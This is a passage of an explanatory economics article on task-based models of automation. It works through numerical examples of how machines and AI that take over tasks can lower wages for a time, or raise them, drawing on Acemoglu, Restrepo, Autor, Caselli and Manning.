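# Task-based models of automation and labour income: when better machines lower wages and when they raise them

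## What a task-based model is and what it says about pay

In a task-based model of the economy, making anything requires many separate tasks, and firms give each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Economists use these models to work out how automation affects pay, and have applied them to industrial robots, office computers and, more recently, AI.

Suppose welders at a car plant earn $30 an hour and make 30 welds an hour, so each weld costs a dollar. If a robot can weld for 99 cents, the plant buys it, and the welders have to compete for other work with the people who already do it. Cars cost almost the same as before, so car sales and the demand for assemblers and inspectors barely rise. If the robot welds for 5 cents instead, the welders lose the same task, but cars get cheaper. People buy more cars and have money left over for other things, and the firms that make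 all this need more people for the tasks robots cannot do. Pay for those tasks can rise enough that even the former welders end up better off.

A robot that is only slightly cheaper than a welder can harm welders more than one that is twenty times cheaper. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the economists most closely associated with this result, call the slightly cheaper kind "so-so" automation because it is good enough for firms to adopt but saves them little money. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) sets out the argument in its most compact form.

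### Who does which task

A task is a unit of work that production needs. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, give the example of a smartphone, which has to be designed, assembled, tested, stored, advertised and shipped. Craft workers, low-skilled workers, robots or people using computerised equipment could do the assembly. A task is narrower than a job. A taxi driver drives, makes arrangements with passengers and collects fares (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018, *Automation and Unemployment*), and a self-driving car would take over only the driving.

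The models usually assume that a machine can completely replace a worker within a single task. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends this as a fair picture of welding robots and order-processing software, while granting that engineers have to maintain the software and that some customers would rather deal with a person. Substituting one task for another is much harder, since extra welds do not make up for missing wiring. The elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how easily firms can do this. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two tasks when their relative price changes by one percent. When it is below one, economists call the tasks complements, and a cheaper supply of one raises the demand for the others.

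In *Modeling Automation* the tasks lie along a line, and total output Y combines the amounts y(i) of all of them:

Y = [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ stands for the elasticity just defined. An hour of labour yields γ(i) units of task i and costs the wage W. An hour of machine time yields η(i) units and costs the rental price R. A firm therefore uses the machine when R/η(i) is less than W/γ(i). The productivity at which the two costs are equal, η(i) = γ(i) × R/W, is the machine's break-even point for that task.

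Under this rule, people can still have work to do even when a machine outperforms them at every task. Suppose an hour of the robot costs $60, twice as much as an hour of the worker. In an hour the robot can make 120 welds or fit 12 wiring looms, and the worker can make 30 welds or fit 10 looms. The robot is faster at both tasks, which economists call an absolute advantage, but it is four times as fast at welding and only 1.2 times as fast at wiring. A weld costs 50 cents by robot and $1 by hand, while a loom costs $5 by robot and $3 by hand. The plant therefore leaves the wiring to people, who have a comparative advantage in it because they are less far behind the robot there than in welding.

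The wage also affects this division of labour. If workers earned $60 an hour, a loom done by hand would cost $6, and the robot would do the wiring too. Because the division of labour in turn affects wages, economists have to solve for both together.

### Why output per worker can rise while the wage falls

Under competition the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of labour. A firm keeps hiring as long as another hour of work adds more than it costs, and rival firms bid the wage up until the gap closes. Output per worker is a different thing, an average over everyone. The two are connected through the labour share, s, which is the fraction of total income that goes to workers:

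W = s × Y/L

where L is the number of workers. The equation is plain accounting, since s is by definition WL/Y, but it makes the puzzle easy to see. The wage falls whenever the labour share shrinks faster than output per worker grows.

In the simplest case, which MIT economist David Autor teaches in *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 1)* (2026), every task receives the same fixed share of spending, so the labour share is the fraction of tasks that people do. If people do 60 of 100 tasks and output per worker is $100,000, the wage is $60,000. If machines then take over ten of those tasks, the labour share drops to 50 percent. The wage falls to $55,000 if output per worker rises by 10 percent, but climbs to $65,000 if output per worker rises by 30 percent. The wage rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20 percent.

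Economists call the first force the displacement effect. With fewer tasks left to people, the same number of workers crowd into them, and each additional worker adds less than before. The second force is the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labour in the remaining tasks because output is cheaper and larger. So-so automation has a full displacement effect but almost no productivity effect.

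The size of the productivity effect also depends on the supply of machines. The supply is elastic if firms can get more machines at the same cost. If the number of machines is fixed, firms compete for them, the rental price rises, and the owners of the machines keep part of the gain. *Modeling Automation* starts from a fixed stock of capital and *Tasks At Work* from an elastic supply, which matters when comparing their results on wages.

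### Four measures of workers' income

Arguments about automation and wages often mix up four quantities. A group's wage is what one kind of worker earns, such as a machine operator without a degree. Total labour income is everything workers are paid, and the average wage is that total divided by the number of people working. The labour share is total labour income as a fraction of all income, including what the owners of machines receive.

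In a hypothetical group of 100 people, half are production workers and half are technicians. Firms automate some of the production work, and total output rises from $8 million to $10 million, while technicians' pay rises from $60,000 to $70,000.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One group's wage (production workers) | $40,000 | $36,000 | down 10% |
| Average wage | $50,000 | $53,000 | up 6% |
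| Total labour income | $5.0 million | $5.3 million | up 6% |
| Labour share | 62.5% | 53% | down 9.5 points |

A newspaper could truthfully report any one of these lines. The average wage and total labour income move together here only because everyone kept working. Suppose 20 production workers drop out because of the lower pay. The average wage among the remaining 80 people rises to $57,250, although none of them gets a raise, and total labour income falls to $4.58 million, less than before the machines came.

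Acemoglu and colleagues hold each group's supply of labour constant in the basic version of their model, while Restrepo lets people work more when pay rises and less when it falls. To calculate the average change in pay, Acemoglu and colleagues weight each group's percentage change by that group's share of income, so the average does not jump merely because low-paid people are no longer counted.

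### The older approach, in which better capital always helps

Before the task approach, and often since, economists modelled technology as a multiplier on capital or labour. Output is Y = F(A_K K, A_L L), where K is capital, L is labour, and A_K and A_L measure how productive each is in all its uses. This kind of technology is called "factor-augmenting". In such a model, better machines have the same effect on output as more machines.

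With this equation, no improvement in capital can lower the wage. *Modeling Automation* proves this assuming only competition, fixed amounts of capital and labour, and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. A one percent rise in A_K then raises the wage by s_K/ε percent, where s_K is capital's share of income and ε is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Both numbers are positive, so the effect is too. With a capital share of 0.35 and an elasticity of 0.7, the wage rises by half a percent. The wage rises because better capital makes labour relatively scarcer, and the equation doesn't allow machines to take over work from people.

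The labour share changes by s_K × (1/ε − 1) percent, which is positive whenever ε is below one. Most estimates of ε are between 0.5 and 1, although some cross-country studies find a value above one. On the usual estimates, automation of this sort would raise both wages and the labour share.

Acemoglu and Restrepo rejected this as a model of automation. Their earlier study of industrial robots in the United States had found lower employment and wages in the places most exposed to them, which the equation rules out. They also tried using the other multiplier, which treats automation as a boost to labour. That lowers the wage only if ε is smaller than the capital share, and with a capital share of 0.3 to 0.4 it is not. They also found the model unrealistic, because a welding robot takes over the welding rather than making every unit of capital in the economy a bit better.

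Economists had long used a model with two kinds of worker, graduates and non-graduates. Autor (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, traces it to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who in 1974 described a race between technology, which raises the demand for educated workers, and schools, which raise the supply. The model tracked the pay gap between American graduates and non-graduates well for decades. But on its usual assumptions, technology can raise some workers' pay more than others' but cannot lower anyone's. Between 1979 and 2017 the real weekly earnings of American men with exactly a high-school diploma fell by 21 percent, and those of men without one by 25 percent, while men with postgraduate degrees gained 43 percent. A growing supply of less-educated workers could have explained the falls within the model, but their share of the workforce was shrinking. Autor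 does not attribute the falls entirely to technology. Weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and foreign competition may each have played a part, and women's earnings rose at every level of education. But even to ask whether technology caused the falls, economists need a model in which advancing technology can lower a group's pay.

### How the task approach developed

Joseph Zeira of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem set out the core of such a model in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998), although Nakamura and Zeira credit an earlier version to Champernowne in 1961. Zeira studied inventions that save labour but need more capital, and showed that producers adopt them only where wages and productivity are high enough to make the machine worth buying, which is the break-even rule applied to whole countries. Zeira later acknowledged that the model implies the labour share drifts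 to zero as machines spread, whereas the historical share had stayed near two-thirds for a long time.

Autor, Levy and Murnane introduced tasks to the study of inequality in 2003. They argued that computers replace people in routine work, which a programmer can write down as step-by-step rules, and help people who solve problems or deal with other people. Autor gave the example of writing a research paper, where computers took over the calculating and proofreading while researchers still came up with the hypotheses. He added in 2022 that this division of work was already changing.

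In *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), Acemoglu and Autor combined these ideas with a trade theory in which countries divide up the production of goods by comparative advantage. They replaced the countries with low-, middle- and high-skilled workers and let machines compete with all three. Their teaching slides (Acemoglu and Autor, 2023) treat the older two-skill model as a special case of the new one.

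Acemoglu and Restrepo then addressed the implication of Zeira's model that automation keeps reducing labour's share of income. In their 2018 work, technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, so the labour share can hold steady if new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones. In 2022 they extended the model to any number of worker groups, each with its own strengths, in a form that economists can estimate from data.

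### Takeover and deepening

The task approach separates two kinds of progress in machines that the older equation combines. In a takeover, a machine improvement moves a task from people to machines, as when robots begin to do the welding or software begins to do the payroll. Economists call this a change at the extensive margin, and *Modeling Automation* represents it as a rise in I, the point on the line of tasks up to which machines can do the work. In deepening, a machine gets better at a task that machines already do, so η(i) rises for some task below I. Autor's examples are an improved tractor and an assembly robot that makes cleaner welds than the last one. Economists call this a change at the intensive margin.

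Deepening is the same as "better capital" in the older approach, and the older conclusion that it raises wages still holds. The older equation leaves out takeover, which can raise or lower wages.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when a machine takes over a task, its productivity at that task jumps from zero to a level that makes it cheaper than the worker. This suits a robot that arrives ready to weld, but many machines improve gradually. When such a machine first breaks even with the worker, switching to it saves the firm nothing, and every improvement after the switch is deepening.

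## How wages fall and then recover as one machine improves

When machines are scarce and a machine improves gradually, people and machines do the task side by side for a while after the machine breaks even. The wage falls during this period and starts to rise again once the last people have left the task, although it can take a very large improvement in the machine before the wage returns to its original level.

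The simplest model with this result has identical workers, a fixed number of machines and equal spending on every task (the Cobb-Douglas assumption). When a task gets cheaper, firms use just enough more of it that they spend the same on it as before. Since everyone earns the same wage and the number of workers doesn't change, the wage and total labour income rise and fall together, but the labour share can move differently.

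### An economy with a fixed number of computers

Suppose the machines are computers, which firms can switch from one task to another. People do 60 of the economy's 100 tasks and computers do 40, so workers get 60 percent of income and computer owners get 40 percent. There are as many hours of computer time as hours of work, so if the wage is $30 an hour, computer time rents for $20 an hour.

Three of the 60 tasks people do are translation. A person translates one page an hour, so a page costs $30. Computers can translate too, but slowly. A computer costs $20 an hour, so it matches a person's cost per page when it translates two-thirds of a page an hour. From here on, the computers improve only at translation.

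Competition leaves firms with no profit, and the model measures all pay in terms of what it can buy. One cost can therefore rise only if another falls:

0.57 × (change in W) + 0.40 × (change in R) + 0.03 × (change in c) = 0

W is the wage, R is the rent for an hour of computer time and c is the cost of a translated page. The weights are the shares of spending on the other 57 human tasks, the 40 computer tasks and translation. The changes are in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when they are small.

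### Below the break-even point

Suppose the computer improves from a tenth of a page an hour to half a page an hour. A page translated by computer now costs $40 instead of $200, but a page translated by a person still costs $30. So firms keep using people, and neither the wage nor the rent changes.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) prove the same thing for a more general model in *The Race Between Man and Machine*. Where people are still the cheaper choice, inventing more machines that could do their work does not change wages or the rent for machines.

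### While people and computers share the work

Once the computer passes two-thirds of a page an hour, firms start to move computers out of their old tasks and into translation. There are no extra computers to be had, so the rent rises. Translators leave to compete for the other 57 tasks, and the wage falls. Both changes make people cheaper relative to computers, and firms stop switching when a page costs the same either way. So for as long as both are translating, the wage must equal the cost of having a computer do an hour's worth of a person's translation:

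W = R/η

where η is the number of pages the computer translates in an hour. The rent must then change by as much as the wage plus the improvement in the computer. Putting this into the cost equation gives

0.60 × (change in W) + 0.40 × (change in W + change in η) = 0

so the change in the wage is −0.40 times the change in η. For every one percent that the computer improves, the wage falls by 0.4 percent. All workers take this cut, including those who have never translated anything, because the workers are identical and former translators can do their jobs.

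The wage stops falling when the last worker leaves translation. Workers then do 57 tasks and computers do 43, so an hour of computer time costs 43/57, or about 0.75, of an hour's wage. The last translator leaves when the computer translates 0.75 pages an hour, 1.13 times its break-even productivity. By then the wage has fallen by 4.8 percent to $28.55. Total output has risen by only 0.2 percent, while the computer owners' income has risen by 7.7 percent.

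### After the computers have taken over translation

Further progress is deepening, as defined in the last section. Spending shares no longer move, so the labour share stays at 57 percent, and the wage and the rent rise in the same proportion. A page now costs R/η, and the cost equation implies that the wage rises by 0.03 percent for every one percent improvement in the computer (η).

So the wage fell more than ten times as fast as it now recovers. It returns to $30 when the computer translates 3.9 pages an hour, about 5.9 times the break-even point.

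| Pages per hour | Multiple of break-even | Wage | Rent for an hour of computer time | Labour share | Total output (start = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | $30.00 | $20.00 | 60% | 100.0 |
| 0.67 | 1 | $30.00 | $20.00 | 60% | 100.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | $28.55 | $21.54 | 57% | 100.2 |
| 1.33 | 2 | $29.04 | $21.91 | 57% | 101.9 |
| 3.92 | 5.9 | $30.00 | $22.63 | 57% | 105.3 |
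| 13.33 | 20 | $31.12 | $23.48 | 57% | 109.2 |

The recovery is slow because output has to grow by about 5 percent to make up for the smaller labour share. Translation is 3 percent of spending, so doubling the computer's speed adds only about 2 percent to output.

How much the computer must improve before the wage recovers depends much more on how many tasks people had to begin with than on how many the computers take over. If computers take over six tasks instead of three, the wage falls by 9.3 percent, but each later improvement also raises output more, and the wage recovers when the computer reaches 6.5 times break-even. If computers had started with 60 tasks and people with 40, losing the same three tasks would have cut the wage by 7.3 percent, and the computer would have had to reach 14 times break-even to restore it.

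The faster the machine improves, the sooner wages recover. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that in several parts of the American economy, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the computer improved at translation by 3 percent a year, the wage would fall for about four years and then take another 55 to recover. If the computer doubled its speed every year, the wage would fall for two months and recover within about two and a half years.

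### Machines that arrive ready-made

If a machine is already better than break-even when it arrives, as Acemoglu and Restrepo usually assume, the economy starts at one of the lower rows of the table. A computer twice as good as break-even lowers the wage by 3.2 percent at once. If it is ten times as good, the wage rises by 1.6 percent without falling first.

Their main result for a fixed stock of capital is that automating one more task lowers the wage if the stock is below a certain amount and raises it if the stock is above that amount. When there are many machines per worker, machine time is cheap and labour expensive, so automating a task saves firms a lot of money, whereas it saves them almost nothing when machines are few.

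Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether automation lowers wages under realistic numbers. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.7 and assumed that people and machines are equally productive at every task. Machines then become worth using when the capital stock is twice a year's output, and for a wide range above that, automating a task lowers the wage. The American capital stock is about three times a year's output, well inside that range. This is a numerical example, not an estimate, because nobody knows how productive the next machine will be compared with the worker it replaces. But it shows that the fall in wages doesn't depend on choosing unusual numbers.

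Acemoglu and Restrepo also consider machines that get better at every task at once, and find that the wage always rises, even though machines take over some tasks from workers. The wage fell in the translation example because the computers improved only at translation. Had they also improved by one percent at the 40 tasks they already did, that would have added 0.4 percent to the wage and exactly cancelled the loss from translation. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model the wage rises, rather than staying the same, because machines suit some tasks better than others, so they take over fewer tasks.

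Their proof that deepening raises the wage assumes only labour and one kind of capital, and it fails when there is a third input. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, separates AI capital from ordinary buildings and equipment, and finds that better AI raises the wage only if AI and labour are not too easily substituted for each other. Yango puts the threshold well above the usual estimates of how easily firms substitute between machines and labour. But those estimates mostly concern older machines, and an AI system that can do most of an office job may be a much closer substitute for a worker than a robot arm was.

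### When tasks are complements

The assumption of equal spending on every task is convenient but probably wrong, because most tasks are complements. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a 10 percent drop in the price of a task leads firms to use about 5 percent more of it, so they spend about 5 percent less on it.

As computers get faster at translation, firms need less computer time for it and spend less on it. They move the freed computers to other tasks, where the computers are worth less because those tasks were already cheap. Human work now limits production, so a larger share of spending goes to it, and the labour share rises along with the wage. With equal spending on every task, deepening would have left the labour share unchanged.

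In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) describes tasks like these as weak links in a chain. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Even if computers could do all their tasks at no cost, output would still be finite, because it would depend on how much of the remaining work people could do.

But workers don't necessarily prefer an economy in which tasks are complements. The table below repeats the translation example with different elasticities, always starting from a wage of $30 and a labour share of 60 percent.

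| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Lowest wage | Computer's productivity at that point (multiple of break-even) | Labour share at that point | Labour share when translation is almost free | Productivity at which the wage is back to $30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (equal spending) | $28.55 | 1.13 | 57.0% | 57.0% | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | $27.25 | 1.26 | 54.3% | 57.5% | about 50 |
| 0.3 | $25.69 | 1.43 | 51.1% | 55.8% | never |

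The fall is deeper because the former translators crowd into tasks that firms don't want much more of. The recovery is slower, or never complete, because very fast translation doesn't help much with other tasks. Even if translation cost nothing, workers in an economy with an elasticity of 0.3 would be almost 3 percent poorer than when they did the translating themselves.

Workers would earn much more if computers improved at all 43 of the tasks that computers do. With the same elasticity of 0.3, the wage would rise towards $67 as the computers' work became free, and the labour share would approach 100 percent. So extreme improvement in a machine that does one narrow task may never raise the wage enough to make up for the jobs lost to it, while broad progress on many tasks that machines already do can more than double the wage.

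Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They base it on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. When capital gets cheaper, firms can use more of it in tasks machines already do and also use it for new tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these studies find.

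Their other piece of evidence is the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computers are now far more powerful and widespread. One would expect this fall if tasks are complements. The evidence is more convincing because computers kept taking over new tasks during those years, which alone would have raised their share. However, the figures come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

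### Which improvements in AI lower wages

In this model, wages mostly do not fall when AI improves at what humans do better. Nobody's pay changed while the computer became five times faster at translation, going from 0.1 to 0.5 pages an hour, though people were still far better at it. The wage fell only while the computer went from 0.67 to 0.75 pages an hour, and it was already recovering by the time the computer matched a human translator's speed of one page an hour.

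Progress on a task lowers the wage only once it reaches the break-even point, and then only until machines have taken over the task. If an AI system goes from hopeless to poor at plumbing, plumbers' pay doesn't change, but the system is closer to the point where further progress may lower it.

Jackson and Kanik (2026) find the same pattern in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, under quite different assumptions. Their model has no machines in fixed supply, and engineers and other workers build the AI. Nobody uses AI until its productivity passes a threshold. Above that threshold, the pay of workers whom AI can replace has to match the price of AI, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. Past a second threshold, AI has taken over all the replaceable work in making ordinary goods, and these workers' pay rises again in line with total output.

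In the paper's illustration, a third of all spending goes to replaceable work, and by the second threshold the wage for that work has dropped by about 45 percent. The recovery also requires that replaceable workers can help build AI, for example by testing it. If only specialists can build it, there is no second threshold and the wage keeps falling. If replaceable workers can build AI without specialists, their wage never falls.

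In both models, the wage falls because AI needs a scarce input, either computers or engineers. If firms could rent any number of computers at the same price, identical workers would not lose when AI took over translation.

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) gives another reason to doubt the saying, unrelated to break-even points. It shows that improving AI where people have the advantage can raise labour's marginal product, because AI can then handle more of the problems that would otherwise have wasted people's time. The paper models how firms pass problems between people and AI, which the translation example leaves out.

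### Farm machinery and computers

*How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, uses the history of farming and computing to argue that workers should want AI to be far better than they are at the tasks it takes over.

Agriculture employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2 percent today. Machines took over nearly all the work that most people did, yet real income per worker is now about 25 times higher, and labour still gets about two-thirds of national income. The makers of combine harvesters are a tiny part of the economy. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4, because people still do much of the work of transporting, packaging and selling them.

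Computers fit the same pattern. A calculation on a smartphone costs almost nothing, and American business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP. People spend several times more on restaurant meals than on computers, because restaurants still need cooks and waiters.

The essay's author admits that none of this works if AI is only marginally better than people, which is so-so automation again. This is the low point for wages in the translation example, when computers have taken 3 percent of all tasks and output has barely grown. The author thinks AI will usually be much better than that, since computers are fast and electricity costs less than wages. But firms also have to pay for the computers, and while computers are scarce, their rent rises as more firms want them, so a very fast machine can still be only slightly cheaper than a person.

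The two histories compare the beginning of a process with its end, so they leave out most of the fall in wages that the model predicts in between. Farm labourers experienced such a fall before the combine harvester. The essay mentions the Swing riots of 1830, when English labourers destroyed threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Landowners' enclosure of common land and a lack of other jobs also contributed to their low pay, and places with more alternative work saw few riots. Nobody in 1830 could have known how many decades the gains would take to arrive.

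Income per worker has also risen over two centuries for many other reasons, such as schooling, new industries and a much larger stock of capital. In a model with a fixed number of machines and a fixed list of tasks, mechanising most of the work would by itself have left labour with a much smaller share of income for a long time. Labour still gets two-thirds of income, perhaps because machines are very cheap or because people took up new tasks instead, but the history of farming doesn't show which.

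We can infer little about the pay of the people whose work computers took over from the small share of GDP spent on computing. Clerks and typists could have lost a lot of pay while computers became cheap, and computers could also have helped to push down the earnings of American men without degrees.

Both examples are also machines that eventually became hundreds or thousands of times cheaper than human labour. The model predicts that such machines are the most likely to leave workers better off. Testing whether slightly better machines lower wages would require looking at machines that stayed only slightly better, and at the years just after firms adopted them.

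## Which workers lose when machines are in elastic supply

If firms can buy as many machines as they want at an unchanged price, the average wage rises when machines take over a job, but the workers who used to do that job can still see their pay fall. In the translation example, all workers lost for a while because computers were scarce and their owners collected a higher rent. With elastic supply there is no such rent, so the gain goes to workers as a whole, though not necessarily to each of them.

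### Many groups of workers

Acemoglu and colleagues sort workers into groups, each with its own productivity at each task. Firms make machines out of the same goods that people consume, at a constant cost, and use them up within the year. A machine therefore earns only what it costs to make, and all output left after replacing the machines goes to workers. Restrepo points out that the same equations describe the long run of an economy where people save and invest, if the interest rate stays constant.

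What matters for a group's pay is its task share, Γ, which is the fraction of the economy's tasks that the group does, weighted by their importance. The wage of group g is

w_g = (y × Γ_g / ℓ_g)^(1/σ)

where y is total output, ℓ_g is the number of workers in the group and σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. So a group earns more when the economy produces more, when it has more tasks to do, and when fewer people share those tasks.

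To begin with, the model rules out competition between groups, so that only one group can do any given task. Machines then become good enough to take over a few tasks. For small changes, the effect on wages is

change in w_g = (1/σ) × (change in y − fraction of its tasks that group g loses)

The first term in the brackets is the productivity effect, which applies to every group, and the second is the displacement effect, which applies only to the displaced group. When tasks are complements, 1/σ is greater than one and magnifies both terms, so displaced workers lose more than they would with equal spending, as in the translation example.

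A second equation determines how much output grows:

sum of s_g × (change in w_g) = sum of s_g × (fraction of tasks lost) × (cost saving on those tasks)

Here s_g is the group's share of total income, which includes payments for machines. The left side is the income-weighted average change in wages, and the right side is the economy's productivity gain. Together the two equations give the change in every group's wage.

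### Two groups and one new machine

Suppose groups A and B have equal numbers of workers, all earning $30 an hour. Each group does 30 percent of the economy's tasks, machines do the other 40 percent, and firms spend equally on every task. Firms then get a new machine that can do a tenth of A's tasks. If they use it for those tasks, A's share of all tasks falls to 27 percent, B's stays at 30 percent, and the machines' share rises to 43 percent.

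Income follows tasks, so A's wage must fall by 10 percent relative to B's. To see how far each wage moves, suppose the machine is only just cheap enough to drive the last A workers out of these tasks. Using it then costs the same as employing A at A's new wage, so it saves firms nothing. The cost of producing everything has to stay the same, which gives

0.30 × (change in A's wage) + 0.30 × (change in B's wage) = 0

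where the changes are in logarithms. A's wage falls as much as B's rises, or 5.1 percent down against 5.4 percent up in ordinary percentages. The wage equation gives the same answer. Output rises by 5.4 percent, A keeps nine tenths of its tasks, and 1.054 × 0.9 is 0.949.

| Cost of doing the tasks by machine (A's original labour cost = 100) | A's wage | B's wage | Average wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
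| 100 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| 94.9 | $28.46 | $31.62 | $30.04 |
| 50 | $29.44 | $32.71 | $31.07 |
| 34.9 | $30.00 | $33.33 | $31.67 |
| 10 | $32.04 | $35.60 | $33.82 |

Between the first two rows, A's workers and the machines share the tasks, and A's wage falls in step with the cost of the machine. Once the machine costs less than 94.9, all further progress is deepening, and both wages rise. A's wage returns to $30 when the machine costs 34.9, about 2.9 times cheaper than A's labour originally was. The average wage never falls, but when A's wage is at its lowest, total pay is up only 0.1 percent and A's workers have lost about a twentieth of their income to B's.

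The figure of 2.9 depends heavily on A being half the workforce. If A did only 10 percent of all tasks and B did 50 percent, losing a tenth of A's tasks would cut A's wage by 8.4 percent, and the machine would have to become almost 200 times cheaper than A's labour to restore it. A small group loses the same fraction of its work, but the savings come from far fewer tasks and mostly raise other people's pay. Workers in a narrow occupation are therefore unlikely to recover their wage by waiting for the machine to get cheaper. They do better by moving into other work, which this version of the model doesn't allow.

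### Why the average wage cannot fall

In this economy only workers can receive the gain from a new machine, because competition leaves firms without profits and machines sell for what they cost to make. If a technology makes production cheaper at the old wages, firms compete for workers until higher wages offset the saving. Restrepo traces this result to Herbert Simon in 1965.

Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning of the London School of Economics give a short proof. In its simplest form, Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, consider one kind of worker and one good, which serves both for consumption and as capital. Under competition and constant returns to scale, payments to workers and to capital add up to exactly the value of output, so

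w × L = F(L, K, θ) − (r + δ) × K

where F is output, K is the stock of machines, θ is the level of technology, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. When θ improves, firms may also buy more machines. But they stop buying at the point where another machine adds exactly what it costs, so those extra purchases cancel out of the equation. All that remains is

L × (change in w) = direct gain in output from the better technology

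which is positive for any kind of technology, including one that replaces workers.

Caselli and Manning prove that when there are many kinds of workers, at least one kind must gain, though it need not be a large one. For the average wage to rise when there are many goods, they add the condition that the price of investment goods, such as machines, must not increase relative to that of consumer goods. In the published version, Caselli and Manning (2019) report that the data support this condition, since investment goods have been getting cheaper. Both versions compare one settled economy with another, so the theorem does not cover the adjustment between them.

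The labour share can fall at the same time. In the two-group example it drops from 60 to 57 percent of income, whatever the machine costs. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) make the stronger claim that a lower labour share would raise the average wage in each of twelve rich countries. They hold capital per hour of work fixed and ask which labour share would maximise the wage. If capital is plentiful, giving it more tasks adds enough output that workers earn more from a smaller share. They estimate that the falling labour share produced about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

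These estimates are less convincing than the principle. Most of the estimated gain comes from the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars. If Autor and Kausik had measured capital in thousands of dollars, the logarithm would have been negative for the United States, and the same formula would have shown a falling labour share lowering wages. The choice of units shouldn't affect the result, but it does because the formula holds overall productivity fixed while tasks move to machines, which amounts to assuming how much better than people the machines are at those tasks.

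### When machines, land or profits take the gain

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the theorem assumes elastic capital, competition and constant returns to scale. If any of these assumptions fails, the gain can go to someone other than workers.

Suppose a new technology makes firms want so many machines that the interest rate rises. Caselli and Manning show that the equation then becomes

L × (change in w) = gain in output − K × (change in r)

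A small rise in the interest rate can cancel the gain to wages. With a capital stock worth three years of output, a technology that adds 1 percent to output would do nothing for wages if it also raised the interest rate by a third of a percentage point. Caselli and Manning doubt that this would happen, because in standard models the long-run interest rate depends on growth and on how patient people are, and they see no reason for automation to make people less patient. *The Labour Market Impact*, a presentation on the Bank of England's website, adds that in such a case workers would be hurt by too little investment in machines, not too much.

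Machines can also get more expensive to make. Caselli and Manning construct an example with workers who make consumer goods and workers who make machines. A new technology makes machines much more useful in the consumer-goods industry, but no easier to build. The price of machines rises, and so does the pay of the people who build them. Owners of machines gain too, and the average wage can fall. Caselli and Manning offer this only as a logical possibility, but AI might fit it for as long as building AI systems takes scarce specialists and chips.

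Constant returns to scale fail when production needs something that nobody can make more of. On a farm of fixed size, robots that work as well as farmhands make each additional farmhand less useful, and the gain goes to the landowner. Caselli and Manning suggest that a rare earth needed to build robots could have the same effect as the fixed supply of land. Economists usually treat labour as the main input in fixed supply, but the theorem requires it to be the only one.

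When firms have market power and charge more than their costs, at least one kind of worker still gains from the technology if the markup stays the same after it arrives. If the technology lets firms raise their markups, perhaps because a few of them control it, wages can fall. Caselli and Manning regard this as a problem with competition more than with the machine itself.

### Automating jobs that pay a premium

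Labour markets are also uncompetitive in a way that matters more for automation. Some jobs pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, because of a union contract, a licence, or an employer who pays extra to keep them motivated. Economists call the difference a rent. It excludes extra pay for rare skills or dangerous work.

A car plant might pay its welders $27 an hour when they could earn $20 in other jobs. If a robot can do an hour's welding for $25, the plant saves $2 an hour by buying it, while each welder loses $7. The economy is $5 worse off, because it spends $25 on a robot to free an hour of work worth only $20 elsewhere. The plant would not have bought the robot if the wage had been $20.

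In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, firms go after these jobs first. Even if machines could do high-premium and low-premium tasks equally well, replacing a worker on a higher wage saves more money. A group's average wage then falls by an additional amount:

extra fall = (pay in the automated tasks ÷ the group's average pay − 1) × fraction of tasks lost

If A's automated tasks had paid 35 percent above A's average, A would lose 3.5 percent on top of the 5.1 percent. The average wage across both groups would also fall, by nearly 2 percent if the machines were only just worth buying, even though machines are in elastic supply and returns to scale are constant. Total labour income would rise only once the machines were about a quarter cheaper than the wage they replaced.

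Acemoglu told Peter Dizikes of MIT News (2026), "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the loss of premium jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains in the United States between 1980 and 2016.

The theory assumes that the premium does not shrink when the robot arrives. If the welders agreed to work for $24, they would keep their jobs at $3 an hour less, and the economy would waste nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument requires only that pay doesn't adjust fully. As evidence, they show that the groups most exposed to automation moved out of high-premium jobs, which they identify partly by how much people's pay drops after a layoff and how rarely workers quit. They also find that, within exposed groups, pay fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles. The theory predicts this, because people at the bottom of a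 group have no premium to lose and machines may be unable to do some of the best-paid jobs.

Deepening doesn't have this cost. A better automatic drill replaces an older drill, so nobody loses a premium.

### Displaced workers compete for other tasks

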